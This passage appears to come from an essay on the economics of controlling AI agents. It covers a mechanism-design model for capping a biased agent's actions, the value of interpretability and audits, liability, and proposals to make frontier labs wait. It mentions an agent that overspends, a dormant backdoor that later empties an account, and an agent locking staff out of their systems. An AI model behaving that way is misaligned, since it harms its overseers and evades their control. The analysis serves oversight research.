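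### How much freedom to give an agent nobody can read

A holder who won't give up capability for a fully legible agent can still restrict an unreadable one. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris work out how strict the restriction should be. In their model, the right action *θ* is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The AI knows *θ* and the holder doesn't. The AI wants to choose *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias, and the holder's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and *θ*. The holder doesn't know *b* either, but has beliefs about it with mean *b̄* and variance *σ*². Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean a small *σ*², since looking inside an AI should make people less uncertain about its bias.

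The holder can only choose which actions to permit. If no possible bias is larger than the resulting cap, the best rule is to permit everything up to:

*a*\* = 1 − √(*b̄*² + *σ*²)

The holder should therefore lower the cap if the AI's bias is larger on average or more uncertain. Asking the AI about its bias and adjusting the cap to its answer can't improve on this. A more biased AI could give the same answers as a less biased one, so the holder could get honest answers only by giving the more biased AI a cap at least as loose.

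Suppose the right size for an order is anywhere from zero to $10,000, and the laboratory agent is equally likely to spend the right amount or $2,000 too much. Both *b̄* and *σ* are then 0.1, and the best cap is about $8,600. If the agent always overspent by exactly $1,000, the average would be the same but the best cap would be $9,000.

In this model, slightly better interpretability reduces the holder's loss when *a*\* is greater than 2*b̄* and increases it when *a*\* is smaller. The loss can increase because a cap restrains the most biased agents and leaves the least biased ones mostly free, so a mixture of good and bad agents can be better than agents that are certain to be mediocre. In the example with orders, the loss can increase only if the agent overspends by about $2,900 or more on average, which the engineers would presumably notice.

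Interpretability is also worth more when the agent is less biased on average, because the holder gives such an agent more freedom and so has more to lose from being wrong about it. But a well-chosen cap can make the holder more willing to accept uncertainty. In an example from Bergemann and colleagues, training methods with lower average bias come with more uncertainty. The holder picks a method with a *σ* of about 0.20 under the best cap available, compared with about 0.11 without a cap. A laboratory with a reliable spending guard may therefore have reason to give up less for legibility.

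The model probably undervalues an audit, though. It reduces the uncertainty while keeping the average bias fixed, which amounts to comparing different kinds of agent, whereas an audit examines one particular agent. Nearly all the value of the audit in this example comes from being able to refuse a design. If the engineers found out whether their agent overspends by nothing or by $2,000 and set the best cap for it, the average loss would fall by only about 5%. If they could reject an overspending agent and keep asking until they got one that doesn't overspend, the loss would disappear.

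The model also describes a steady bias in a known direction and an agent that can't get around its cap, so it offers little guidance about a backdoor that does nothing for a year and then empties the account.

### When paying is worthwhile

A simple inequality shows what the holder has to weigh. Let *r* be the amount by which legibility reduces the chance of serious harm, *H* the harm the holder would suffer, *D* the delay in months, and *G* what the holder loses for each month of delay. Ignoring any increase in running costs, a holder who cares only about its own interests should pay if:

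*r* × *H* > *D* × *G*

Suppose legibility delays the laboratory by three months, at $100,000 a month, and a bad agent would do $5 million of damage. Legibility is then worth paying for if it reduces the chance of that damage by more than 6 percentage points. But if $4 million of the damage would fall on other people, a selfish holder counts only the remaining $1 million, so the reduction has to be more than 30 points.

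A holder with a large lead loses less from each month of delay, so it is more likely to require legible designs when rivals do not. Fear of its own agent also makes a holder more likely to require them, and can be reason enough even for one that doesn't care about anybody else. People at the laboratory who believe the agent might lock them out of their own systems would expect to suffer most of the harm themselves.

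The law can make the holder responsible for harm to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to exercise reasonable care, but that liability isn't enough by itself. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and says that under liability alone "the incentives do not line up". One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has too little incentive to prevent the largest harms.

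An agreement among competitors makes delay less damaging, because a company doesn't fall behind if its rivals wait too. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development only if well-resourced leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Scientific American reported that the laboratories would also need a credible way to show they had slowed down. An agreement to use only legible designs would be similarly difficult to verify, because inspectors would need to see the designs. Companies may be reluctant to show them, since a legible design is easier for a competitor to learn from if it leaks.

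A holder is less likely to keep its agents legible if customers can't tell them from unreadable ones. Until something goes wrong, customers may notice only that the legible agent is slower or more expensive. Amodei is more hopeful about reputation. He says Anthropic's recruits sometimes tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Legible design might spread this way, but Amodei acknowledges that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

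### Making everyone wait

Amodei's essay, published in November 2026, proposes a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. A company should be willing to accept a longer delay when its competitors share it, and the proposed legal wait is at least four times as long as Anthropic's. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a 14-day wait is equivalent to a 10% increase in cost, and a wait of 60 to 90 days to a 50% to 90% increase.

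Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial". This is some evidence that a company will accept a delay for the sake of caution before its competitors have to. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race. The leader is in the best position to wait and may also benefit if everybody slows down while it is ahead, so a company in third place might behave differently.

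A similar rule for agents designed by an oracle would help the holder a good deal. With 90 days, the six engineers could do almost their whole audit without falling behind any rival the rule covered. With 60 days, they would have about 2,000 of their 3,000 hours, enough to read 400,000 lines of code carefully once.

The rule would only give them time, though. A competitor could spend the same 90 days running ordinary tests on weights that nobody can read, and then be free to use them. Waiting also doesn't make a legible agent cheaper to run. If it costs ten times as much as an unreadable one, it will still be about eleven months behind after the wait. A government that wanted companies to use legible designs would have to require them, or at least require checks that an unreadable design couldn't pass.

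Companies outside the law's reach wouldn't have to wait. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he combines his proposal with export controls and safety talks with China. If a 90-day wait delayed a company by the full 90 days, it could use up nearly all of the 93-day lead the best closed models had over Kimi K3.1 Pro.
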